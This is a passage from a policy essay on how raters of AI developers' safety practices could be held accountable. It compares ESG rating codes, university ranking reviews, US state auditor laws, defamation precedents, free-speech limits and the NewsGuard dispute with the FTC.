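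Most of the big raters take part. Morningstar Sustainalytics' *ICMA owned Code of Conduct for ESG Ratings and Data Products Providers* (2024) announced that the company had signed the code to cover its ESG Risk Ratings. LSEG's *The Code of Conduct for ESG Ratings and Data Providers* (2024) is a self-written "statement of compliance", and MSCI (2025) completed a similar self-attestation. Pfaff and Utermarck's *The evolving landscape of ESG ratings and data products* (2026) reported that 42 providers had signed and 23 had submitted a statement. Some of the other 19 may still have been within their six- or twelve-month deadlines.

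ICMA lists the signatories but "does not investigate or confirm adoption" of the code. The law firm Linklaters saw no proposal for any other body to review the statements, so signatories certify themselves. Singapore's arrangement seems better designed. Raters there complete a checklist, and ICMA keeps separate lists of those that had a third party audit it and those that did not. Readers can see which claims have been audited, although ICMA does not confirm those either.

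The ICMA code's effect is hard to determine. Pfaff and Utermarck, who work for ICMA, credit voluntary codes with real improvements in transparency, citing the information that raters now put on their websites and in their statements. But the EU was preparing and passing its regulation over the same period, which gave raters another reason to publish more.

The FCA's own research suggests that practice still falls well short of the code. Botsis, Ennis and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the UK ESG Ratings Market*, surveyed 26 raters in the first half of 2025, more than a year after the code's launch. Ten of the 12 largest were among them. The raters described their own practices:

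- 85% published a high-level account of their method, and 58% a detailed one.
- 42% disclosed conflicts of interest that might compromise their ratings.
- 38% published terms of engagement telling companies when they could expect questions and a chance to review.
- 27% regularly evaluated their methods against the ratings those methods had produced.

The code recommends all of these practices. The figures combine signatories with other raters, so they can't show whether signing made a difference. They are also self-reported, and raters are unlikely to have understated their own openness.

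Investors are divided on whether codes have made ESG ratings and data transparent enough. When ICMA asked 14 of its members, nearly all large asset managers, two said yes, six said regulation was still needed, and six said it was too early to tell. The sample is tiny, but ICMA's own members might have been expected to view its code more favorably.

Signatories also knew that binding rules might follow, and the UK has since finalized such rules in the FCA's *PS26/22*. A firm that expects to be regulated benefits from adopting similar practices early. AI safety raters that publish for free have no such rules to prepare for, so fewer of them might sign a code, or those that sign might put less effort into following it.

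### University rankings and the Berlin Principles

University rankings are in some ways a closer match for AI safety grades. Times Higher Education (THE), QS and the other well-known rankers grade universities that did not ask to be graded, and make the results free to read. They also reduce large, complicated institutions to a single position. However, several rankers sell services to universities, whereas the main AI safety raters do not charge developers.

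In 2006, a group of rankers and higher education experts met in Berlin and adopted 16 principles for good rankings. Under the Berlin Principles, rankers should be open about their methods, make their weights prominent, limit changes to those weights, and publish in a way that lets them correct errors. The group became the IREG Observatory, which later began auditing rankings against criteria that drew on the principles. A ranking that passes can carry an "IREG Approved" label.

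An audit goes well beyond what the ICMA code requires. But rankers choose whether to apply for one, so the public seldom hears about the rankings that would have failed. People who run rankings have also sat on the IREG Observatory's executive committee. They know the work well, but they have reason to be lenient with a colleague who may later audit them.

### The INORMS review

The International Network of Research Management Societies (INORMS), by contrast, reviewed university rankers whether or not they wanted it. Its member societies represent the staff who manage research at universities. When Elizabeth Gadd asked representatives of twelve societies what a new working group on research evaluation should tackle, they unanimously chose the world rankings, as Gadd and Holmes recall in *Rethinking the rankings*.

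The INORMS group drew up a list of good practice for university rankers and consulted the wider research community on it. The latest version is *Fair and responsible university assessment* (2022). The list covers governance, transparency, rigour and whether a ranking measures what matters to the universities in it. The group turned each item into questions and invited six rankers to assess themselves. International experts then made their own assessments, and Richard Holmes, a specialist in rankings, calibrated these, according to INORMS's *Rethinking Global University Rankings*.

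Gadd, Holmes and Shearer found in *Developing a Method for Evaluating Global University Rankings* that the Leiden Ranking, produced by a research centre at Leiden University, came closest to meeting the criteria, while the THE and US News rankings scored poorly on all of them. One of the expert reviewers came from Projeto Métricas, a Brazilian project on university metrics, whose *Evaluating World University Rankings* concluded that the rankings in general needed much improvement. Readers can learn more from these results than from ICMA's list of signatories, which doesn't distinguish careful raters from careless ones.

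However, INORMS was not a neutral reviewer, because research managers work for the universities that rankers grade. Gadd and Holmes say these managers feel the effects of rankings especially keenly. The published criteria limit this problem, because a ranker that thinks its score is unfair can point to the question the experts got wrong. A review of AI safety raters by the developers' own policy staff would need much more than published criteria to be credible.

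The review's effect on the rankers is harder to establish. The Leiden centre released a fully open edition of its ranking in 2024, with data anyone can use to recompute the results, but it already favoured open data and had the least to fix. An expert group convened by the United Nations University later criticized four major rankings, including THE and US News, partly over what they disclose about how they calculate their scores. This suggests that the review's low scores did not lead the biggest rankers to become fully open.

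INORMS has since also tried to influence universities through its More Than Our Rank scheme, which invites them to describe strengths that rankings miss. DORA's *INORMS Initiatives* gives an undated count of 18 signatories, compared with the roughly 2,000 universities that the largest rankings cover. A university that did well in a ranking has little reason to play it down, so the rated institutions can't be relied on to hold the rater accountable.

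### Conditions set by users

A rater can ignore an outside reviewer more easily than a newspaper that stops printing its grades. Newspapers and other users could agree to cite or use only grades that meet stated conditions, such as a published method and a chance for companies to correct factual errors.

In finance, some companies issue bonds whose terms depend on whether they meet a sustainability target, and a few use an ESG rating as the target. Pfaff and Utermarck note that guidance on these bonds tells such companies to explain why a rating is the best indicator and to disclose whether they solicited it. This helps investors interpret the rating, but the guidance applies to the borrower, who could follow it while using a rater with a poor method.

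Under the Associated Press's guidance to journalists, a pollster's refusal to disclose who paid for a poll or how it was done is a reason not to report the poll. Editors could adopt a similar rule for AI safety grades, and reporters could apply it in a few minutes. The rule would cover disclosure but not the quality of the method, which a reporter on deadline can't be expected to judge.

Users of ratings do not seem to demand much openness. Botsis and colleagues asked UK financial firms how they chose an ESG rater. Breadth of coverage ranked first, with 17%, while transparency about data and methods received 8%. These firms pay for ratings and often employ people to check them, yet 22% had found problems with a rating's transparency, accuracy or method that the rater did not resolve in a satisfactory time. Readers of a free index have less expertise and cannot put pressure on the rater by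 cancelling a subscription.

Some users of ratings give raters more power without setting conditions. Gadd and Holmes report that universities can lose access to certain funding because of their position in a ranking. A government that excluded AI suppliers with low grades would give raters power in the same way.

No newspaper, investor or government is known to have set such conditions for AI safety grades. A rater's funders are probably best placed to start, since they already have a contract with the rater and can stop paying. A foundation could make its grant depend on a published method, declarations of interest from the graders, and a public log of corrections. Its conditions should concern only procedure, because a funder that could object to a grade would create a new conflict of interest. Grant conditions would not affect a volunteer with no funding, like Stein-Perlman when he started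 AI Lab Watch.

### What might work for AI safety raters

None of the main AI safety raters is known to have signed the ICMA code or an equivalent, or to have gone through a review like the one INORMS carried out. The Stanford index has perhaps come closest, but its outside reviewers in 2025 commented only on the new indicators and did not check how the researchers later applied them.

Adopting a code need not be expensive. The TPI Centre (2025), which publishes free assessments of how companies are preparing for a low-carbon economy, reported on its adherence to both the ICMA code and Hong Kong's version in a single document. The ICMA code is open to any organization that considers it relevant, and signatories can apply it in proportion to their size. An AI safety rater could sign it now, or write its own two-page statement on the same six subjects.

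A statement would be worth more if someone read it critically, and there are so few raters that one review could cover all of them. The raters should not review each other, though. If SaferAI reviewed the AI Safety Index, for example, it would partly be reviewing its own indicators and evidence. Academics who study rankings or research evaluation would be a better choice, provided they take no money from the raters or the developers.

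Reviewers of AI safety raters could follow the INORMS design: publish their questions, start from the raters' own answers, and print each rater's reply beside its score. Repeating the review every year would show which raters had fixed which problems. A rater can wait for the embarrassment of a single bad review to pass, and journalists are more likely to remember a result they have seen before. If no journalist or funder paid attention even then, the review would probably achieve as little with AI safety raters as the INORMS review seems to have achieved with THE and US News.

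### Who reviews the reviewers?

One objection to outside reviews is that if raters need reviewers, those reviewers would seem to need reviewers too, and so on forever. Each new layer would cost money and could bring its own biases. On this view, it would be better to stop at the raters and let readers make up their own minds.

A reviewer of raters can check facts about a rater's work without grading the developers again. For example, it can report that the Summer 2026 Index gives OpenAI two different grades without judging which one the company deserves. It can also check whether a rater publishes declarations of interest, keeps its old editions online or sends companies its evidence in advance. Anyone who doubts the reviewer's answers can look up the same facts, so the reviewer does not need another institution to review it in turn.

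The IREG Observatory similarly described the INORMS project as "emphatically not a ranking of rankers" but a way to identify strengths and weaknesses. That description fits the factual INORMS criteria, such as whether a ranking discloses its weights, better than those that require judgement, such as whether it measures what matters. THE could fairly ask who gave INORMS the authority to make such judgements, and the regress objection has some force there. A reviewer of AI safety raters should therefore report factual checks separately from opinions about the choice of indicators, and should not combine the two into one score.

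A rater could pass every factual check in this kind of review and still have poor judgement about AI. Critics are free to say so, and a published method gives them specific choices to criticize. But a reviewer who argues that Mistral deserved better than an F is also acting as a rater, and owes readers the same disclosures as the original one.

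## What law can require of raters, and where free speech limits it

A rater can refuse to sign a code or answer a reviewer and carry on as before, so only a law could compel it to publish its method or correct a mistake. Illinois and California both passed laws in 2026 on outside checks of AI developers, but they wrote those laws for auditors, who see a company's internal evidence, rather than for raters who work mostly from public material. Any law for raters would also have to respect their right to free speech.

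### Auditors in Illinois and California

From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, including the duty to follow its own framework. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

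In Illinois, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but may not make the payment depend on the result. The auditor's report must name the people who worked on it, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe their method and the kinds of evidence they reviewed. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Unless the developer redacts the conflict disclosures, readers will learn more about the auditors' conflicts than the Future of Life Institute tells them about those of its reviewers.

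The redactions are a weakness because the developer makes them. It must explain each one as far as it safely can, but DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. If the developer redacts an embarrassing paragraph and cites cybersecurity, officials may have no way to check that reason.

In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on outside evaluation of AI, CIO Dive reported. The first creates a public registry of AI auditors, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors must give the state a description of their procedures and the standards they use. The state will publish this description, but auditors may redact trade secrets. They must also keep the evidence behind each audit for ten years. Anyone can report misconduct,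 and the state can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem.

The second law, SB 813, is voluntary. By 2028, the state will set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). A designated organization must report every year on its methods and on relevant changes to its funding, but no developer has to hire one.

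Earlier drafts of SB 813 would have given such organizations far more power. One gave a developer a defense in court if an approved body had certified its system, and a later one made courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows one of the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. This seems wise, because developers would have had a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier if a certificate protected them from lawsuits.

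### How independent an auditor must be

The three laws take different approaches to independence:

| | Illinois auditors | Registered auditors in California | Verification organizations in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by the audited firm | Allowed, if it does not depend on the result | Allowed, if reasonable | Allowed at market rates, if it does not depend on the result |
| Other financial ties | Forbidden in both directions | Forbidden if they could be expected to impair independence | The organization must identify and manage them |
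| Former employees of the firm | No specific rule | May not audit work they had a material part in during the past 12 months | No specific rule |
| Auditing one's own work | No specific rule | Forbidden | No specific rule |
| Where the method appears | The audit report, which the developer publishes with redactions | The public registry | An annual report to the state |

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) accepts no money from developers, a stricter rule than any of these laws imposes. That removes the most obvious temptation to go easy on them, but the rule would be hard to apply to every auditor in Illinois, where each large developer will need an audit every year and somebody will have to pay for it. A state could still have developers fund the audits, and remove much of the temptation, by collecting a fee from all of them and choosing the auditors itself.

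Independence is also of little use to an auditor without access to evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage of AVERI and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks that would remain reliable even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. Illinois gives auditors access to everything they reasonably need, but lets developers require them to read it on site and limit the notes they take. Even an independent auditor could struggle to defend a harsh finding without copies of the evidence.

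An unsolicited rater takes no fee, so it can easily adopt AVERI's rule on money. It could also adopt California's 12-month rule for former employees, but shares those employees kept from an old job would have to be handled separately.

### Do the laws reach unsolicited graders?

Illinois regulates only the developer and the auditor it hires. California's AB 1405 is slightly less clear. It defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses an AI system or model "on behalf of a third party", but the Future of Life Institute produces its AI Safety Index on its own initiative. A covered audit must also assess internal controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law, but most raters grade public evidence against criteria they chose themselves.

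SaferAI comes closer to the definition of an AI auditor because it grades safety frameworks, which California's SB-53 requires large developers to have. It is therefore arguably assessing a process that the law makes necessary. The ban on unregistered audits also applies to any "person", without repeating the words about a third party. Still, applying the ban to SaferAI seems strained, because the registry is for AI auditors and a grader who works for nobody else does not fit that definition. If an insurer paid SaferAI to check whether xAI was following its framework, however, SaferAI might well need to register. California could settle the matter in its regulations by exempting people who publish assessments of public material on their own initiative.

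The Illinois law may still help unsolicited raters, because the published audit reports will give them evidence they cannot get now. It also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they make them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This ban would presumably cover a developer's answers to the institute's survey, since it is not limited to official filings.

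### When a company can sue over a grade

Under existing law, a rated company can sue a rater for defamation. In the United States, it has to show that the rater made a false statement of fact. The Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that calling a statement an opinion does not protect it if it implies a false fact, but that a statement on a public matter is protected if it cannot be proved false.

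A company that is a public figure must also prove "actual malice", meaning the rater knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. OpenAI and Google would almost certainly count as public figures in a dispute about AI safety.

*Aviation Charter v. Aviation Research Group/US* (2005) is perhaps the closest precedent for a lawsuit over an AI safety grade. The defendant rated the safety of charter airlines, partly from government records. It gave a poor rating to Aviation Charter, which had operated the plane that crashed in 2002, killing Senator Paul Wellstone and seven others. Aviation Charter sued for defamation, among other claims, and lost without a trial. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit reasoned that although some of the underlying data could be verified, the rater's interpretation of the data was a subjective judgement.

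Unsolicited ratings can have the same protection. In 1993, a Colorado school district sold bonds without hiring Moody's to rate them. Moody's published a negative outlook on the bonds during the sale, and the district claimed the outlook raised its borrowing costs. In *Jefferson County School District v. Moody's* (1999), another federal appeals court ruled for Moody's because its statements were too vague to be proven false.

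On this reasoning, Mistral would have little chance of winning a lawsuit over its F. It would have a better chance if an Index evidence sheet stated that Mistral had no policy on a subject when it had published one. Mistral would then have a factual statement to dispute, though it would still need to prove actual malice if it were a public figure.

*Suzuki v. Consumers Union* shows how a rater can face legal trouble over the facts behind a rating. In 1988, Consumers Union, which publishes *Consumer Reports*, rated the Suzuki Samurai "Not Acceptable" because the car had tipped up in an emergency steering test. Suzuki sued in 1996, claiming that the testers had rigged the result. According to evidence the court described, the Samurai first completed the usual course without tipping. A senior employee then said that if nobody else could roll the car, he would, and the testers changed the course.

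A trial judge threw out the case, but in 2002 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit revived it. The court held that a jury could reasonably find actual malice, but did not decide whether Consumers Union had rigged the test. Judge Alex Kozinski and several colleagues later objected that the ruling would discourage consumer groups from criticizing dangerous products. The two sides settled in 2004 without any payment. Consumers Union stood by its test, but clarified that "easily rolls over in turns," its description of the car, referred to the severe turns in that test.

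"Not Acceptable" was a judgement, but Consumers Union supported it with a statement about what had happened on a test track. A rater that ran its own tests on AI developers could face a similar legal claim if it kept changing them until a model failed. A dated method, fixed before testing, would be good evidence that it had not done so. A rater may have good reasons to change a test halfway through, but it should publish the results of both versions.

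If a rater asks a company to fact-check a rating and then publishes an error after the company has sent proof of it, the company can use that exchange as evidence of recklessness in a defamation suit. Not asking is also risky, because the Supreme Court found in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989) that deliberately avoiding the truth can be evidence of actual malice. It is safer for the rater to ask, correct any errors and record why it rejected the company's other objections.

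European courts pay more attention to how a rater reached its judgement. In 1975, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that publishers of product tests have wide discretion as long as their tests are neutral, competent and aimed at objectivity. In England and Wales, the Defamation Act 2013 protects an honest opinion only if the statement indicates its basis, at least in general terms. A rater that publishes its method and evidence is therefore in a stronger legal position in these courts.

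But even a hopeless lawsuit can frighten a small rater. Suzuki's lasted eight years, and few non-profits could afford to defend themselves for that long. Many American states let courts dismiss weak claims against public speech early, and in 2024 the EU adopted a directive with similar protections for cross-border cases. AI safety raters probably need such protection more than developers need new grounds to sue.

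### Can a state make raters explain themselves?

Under the First Amendment, American courts are suspicious of laws that compel speech as well as laws that ban it. A recent case in Texas concerns proxy advisers, firms that recommend how investors should vote at companies' annual meetings. The two largest are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis.

A 2025 Texas law, SB 2337, requires a proxy adviser that bases a recommendation partly on environmental, social or other non-financial factors to state prominently that the advice is not given solely in shareholders' financial interest. The adviser must also explain why, notify the company concerned and post a notice on its own website. ISS and Glass Lewis sued, arguing that Texas was making them denounce their own advice and penalizing views it disliked. In August 2025, Judge Alan Albright issued preliminary injunctions barring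 Texas from enforcing the law against the two firms while their cases continued. Judges issue such orders when they expect the challengers to win, but the orders don't settle the case.

States have more freedom to require plain facts in commercial advertising. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed them to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a business's services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. The Texas notice is hard to fit into this exception because investors disagree about whether considering climate change serves their financial interests. A seller of AI safety ratings would have a much weaker objection to a rule requiring its advertising to disclose fees from the companies it rates.

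A free index is not advertising, so this exception probably would not cover it. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made large social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A state that required the Future of Life Institute to explain what it means by "existential safety" could face the same objection. Even the duty to publish a method, the mildest of the four proposed for raters, might be unconstitutional if a state imposed it on everyone who grades AI developers. Requiring raters to name their donors would also raise the problem of donor privacy.

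Licensing raters would be even riskier. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), financial regulators tried to stop an unregistered publisher from selling newsletters with general investment advice. The Supreme Court ruled for the publisher based on the wording of the investment adviser law, but three justices thought the ban would violate the First Amendment.

European law allows more regulation of this kind. The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but permits restrictions that are lawful and necessary in a democratic society, for example to protect other people's rights or reputations. The EU can therefore require commercial ESG raters to publish their methods. A 2017 directive also requires proxy advisers to disclose the main features of their methods, their sources and how they manage conflicts of interest.

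Proxy advisers in the EU must publish the same information whatever they recommend, while the notice that Texas law requires depends on the reasons behind the advice. An American state that copied the EU's neutral approach and applied it only to paid services would have a better chance in court than Texas, though it might still lose.

### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

NewsGuard, a company founded in 2018, uses journalists to rate the reliability of thousands of news sites on a scale from 0 to 100. Its customers include ordinary subscribers, AI companies and firms that advise advertisers, according to WTOP News' *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026). NewsGuard is unusually open for a rater. It publishes its nine criteria and the points each is worth, such as 22 for not repeatedly publishing false or egregiously misleading content. It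 asks publishers for comment before marking their sites down, includes any reply in the review, and adds dated notes when it corrects or updates a review.

Even so, NewsGuard ended up in a fight with the US government. It had given the website of Newsmax, a television network friendly to President Trump, a score of 20. NewsGuard says Newsmax then repeatedly urged Republican lawmakers and regulators to act against it. Newsmax told the Associated Press that NewsGuard co-founder Steven Brill was a Democratic activist who had started the company to deprive conservative media of advertising.

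Some of NewsGuard's scores don't fit that accusation. Truthdig's *Trump's FTC Wages War on Media Criticism* cites examples from the *Wall Street Journal*, including a higher score for the conservative *National Review* (92.5) than for CNN (80). Fox News (69.5) also scored higher than the liberal MS NOW (49.5). A few examples can't rule out bias, but they show that NewsGuard doesn't simply rank sites by their politics.

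In November 2024, Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts that might break antitrust law. In May 2025 the FTC, which enforces that law, ordered NewsGuard to hand over records going back to 2018. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that the order covered the rating system, journalistic materials, communications, and the identities of employees and rated entities. NewsGuard produced more than 41,000 pages before going to court to stop the demand.

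The FTC also put conditions on a merger between two advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic. According to the FTC (2025), the final order bars Omnicom from withholding advertising from publishers because of their political or ideological viewpoint unless a client specifically asks it to. NewsGuard says the order effectively prevents Omnicom from using NewsGuard's ratings.

In April 2026, the FTC reached a settlement with three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The settlement stops them from directing clients' money according to views on "the veracity of news reporting" or "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" without an explicit request. Those phrases fairly describe what NewsGuard rates.

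The FTC does have a legitimate interest in this market. Competing advertising companies that agree not to buy space from certain publishers may be breaking the law, and a shared list of ratings could help them coordinate. The FTC (2026) presented the April settlement as a way to stop such collusion. But it could have forbidden the companies to coordinate and left each free to choose its own ratings. The settlement also restricts the use of judgements about journalistic standards, which is a much broader limit and hurts a rater that was not a party to the settlement.

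Courts have responded differently to the FTC's demands. Media Matters, a liberal group that criticizes conservative media, challenged a similar demand after reporting that companies' ads were appearing beside Nazi content on X. In August 2025, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand as likely retaliation for protected speech, according to Nover's *Judge blocks FTC probe into liberal media watchdog*. The government had replied that it was not singling out Media Matters, since the demand was one of 17 related to advertising boycotts. An appeals court kept the injunction in place that October (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2025).

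NewsGuard has been less successful. The FTC withdrew its demand in April 2026, saying the settlement had made it unnecessary. Judge Dabney Friedrich then denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm, although she left it free to ask again.

NewsGuard appealed, arguing that the FTC was restricting its speech by imposing a financial burden on it (MLex, *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe*, 2026). The FTC answered that neither the withdrawn demand nor the merger terms had caused irreparable harm (Perlman, *FTC Tells DC Circ. No Harm From Dropped NewsGuard Probe*, 2026). At the appeals court hearing on 6 October 2026, the judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the kind of harm the company had suffered (Perlman, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*, 2026).

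Another judge in the same district has taken a broader view of harm. WSOC-TV's *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC* reports that Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the early review of ABC's broadcast licenses and treated a campaign of retaliation as an irreparable injury in itself. If the appeals court agreed, raters could challenge investigations much earlier.

NewsGuard may also benefit from *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that officials may not use their regulatory powers to coerce others into punishing speech they dislike. Legal analysts have cited that ruling in connection with the dispute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026). The ruling seems relevant because the FTC's merger condition and settlement bind NewsGuard's potential customers rather than NewsGuard itself.

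The FTC did all of this without a law on raters. A new law could give officials another excuse to demand an AI safety rater's drafts, emails and survey correspondence after a grade that embarrassed a political ally. The EU forbids its officials to interfere with the content of ESG ratings, but a rule like that might not stop a burdensome request for documents, because the request wouldn't change the grade. NewsGuard was able to hand over 41,000 pages and keep operating, but a one-person rater facing a similar demand might close.

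Any law on raters should therefore let officials check only the disclosures it requires, such as a published method or a list of funders. A rater should be able to challenge a wider demand in court before complying, and recover its legal costs if it wins.

### What more liability did to credit ratings

The law can also hold raters accountable by making it easier to sue them over poor ratings. The United States tried this in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, its main financial reform after the 2008 crisis. The act let investors proceed with a fraud suit against a credit rating agency by showing a strong likelihood that it had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the facts behind a rating.

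The Act also exposed agencies to liability as experts if they allowed a bond's official sales documents to include their ratings. The agencies refused permission, which kept their ratings out of the documents where investors were most likely to see them. The rules for some bonds backed by loans required these documents to disclose ratings, so new sales of these bonds stalled until the Securities and Exchange Commission said it would not enforce the requirement.

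In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015), Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang studied how the agencies rated American corporate bonds between 2006 and 2012. If the threat of lawsuits had made agencies more careful, their ratings should have become more accurate. Instead, the researchers found three signs that they had become more defensive:

- **Lower ratings:** The odds that a bond would be rated below investment grade rose by about 19%, after the researchers accounted for companies' finances and the state of the economy.
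- **More false warnings:** More of the bonds with these low ratings went on to avoid default over the following year.
- **Less informative downgrades:** Bond and share prices reacted less when an agency lowered a rating.

The changes were larger in industries where Fitch, the smallest of the three main agencies, had a small market share. The researchers take this as a sign that agencies were protecting their reputations, because earlier research suggests that reputation matters more to agencies where Fitch offers less competition.

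The Act affected all the agencies at once, so the study had no similar group of unaffected agencies for comparison, and some of the change may have been a delayed response to the embarrassment of 2008. Investors might also accept extra false warnings if the ratings missed fewer defaults. Ed deHaan's *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (2017) is more favorable to the agencies, finding that corporate ratings performed better after the crisis, even though investors relied on them less. But deHaan studied the period after the crisis as a whole, so his results don't show that the new liability caused the improvement.

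For AI safety raters, the effect of liability would depend on who could sue. Credit rating agencies mainly feared lawsuits from investors who had relied on ratings that were too high, so lower ratings were safer. Developers with low grades are the most likely to sue an AI safety rater, so a rater afraid of lawsuits would give higher grades. If readers could also sue when a company with a B caused a disaster, the rater might give every company a low grade. Neither kind of lawsuit would encourage the rater to study the evidence more closely, unless courts looked only at whether it had followed its own procedures.

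### No statute, a limited one, or duties for all

Lawmakers could leave AI safety raters alone. Defamation law already covers the worst factual errors, there are only a few raters, and the main ones publish much of their work without being told to. Leaving them alone also gives hostile officials no new powers. But defamation law can't make a rater reveal that a developer pays it, or explain why it changed last year's grade. Those gaps would matter much more if somebody began selling safety ratings to developers.

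A law that covered every rater would close the gaps but do too much harm. A definition of "rater" broad enough to include Stein-Perlman would probably also include a newspaper that ranked chatbots for child safety. US courts might well strike down such a law. Even if it survived, unpaid critics would be the most likely to stop publishing ratings, since they have the least to gain from them.

Duties limited to raters that charge, or whose grades have legal consequences, seem better than either. The law would need to define charging narrowly, because newspapers, *Consumer Reports* and NewsGuard all charge their readers, and selling a publication does not make its contents advertising. The clearest case for regulation is a rater that takes money from the companies it rates, whether as a fee or as a grant large enough to affect its judgement. The law could require such a rater to disclose that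 money wherever it advertises its ratings, and to publish its method and keep past grades available. Some of these duties could still be challenged in American courts, but a rule about payments would be relatively easy to defend.

Laws that rely on ratings need a different approach, because raters don't control how governments use their work. If a state excluded AI suppliers graded below C, it would be unfair to impose new duties on a non-profit that had never asked for that role. The state could instead accept grades only from raters that applied and agreed to its conditions, much as California will designate verification organizations only if they apply. Those conditions could include declaring interests and giving companies a chance to correct factual errors. A rater that refused them could still publish whatever grades it liked.

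Under this approach, officials would have no power to order some bad raters to improve, including any free rater that hid its donors or refused to correct mistakes. Readers and reviewers could still criticize such a rater, and a company could sue it over a damaging false statement. This is a real drawback, but probably a smaller one than giving general authority over raters to governments that buy from AI developers or quarrel with them.
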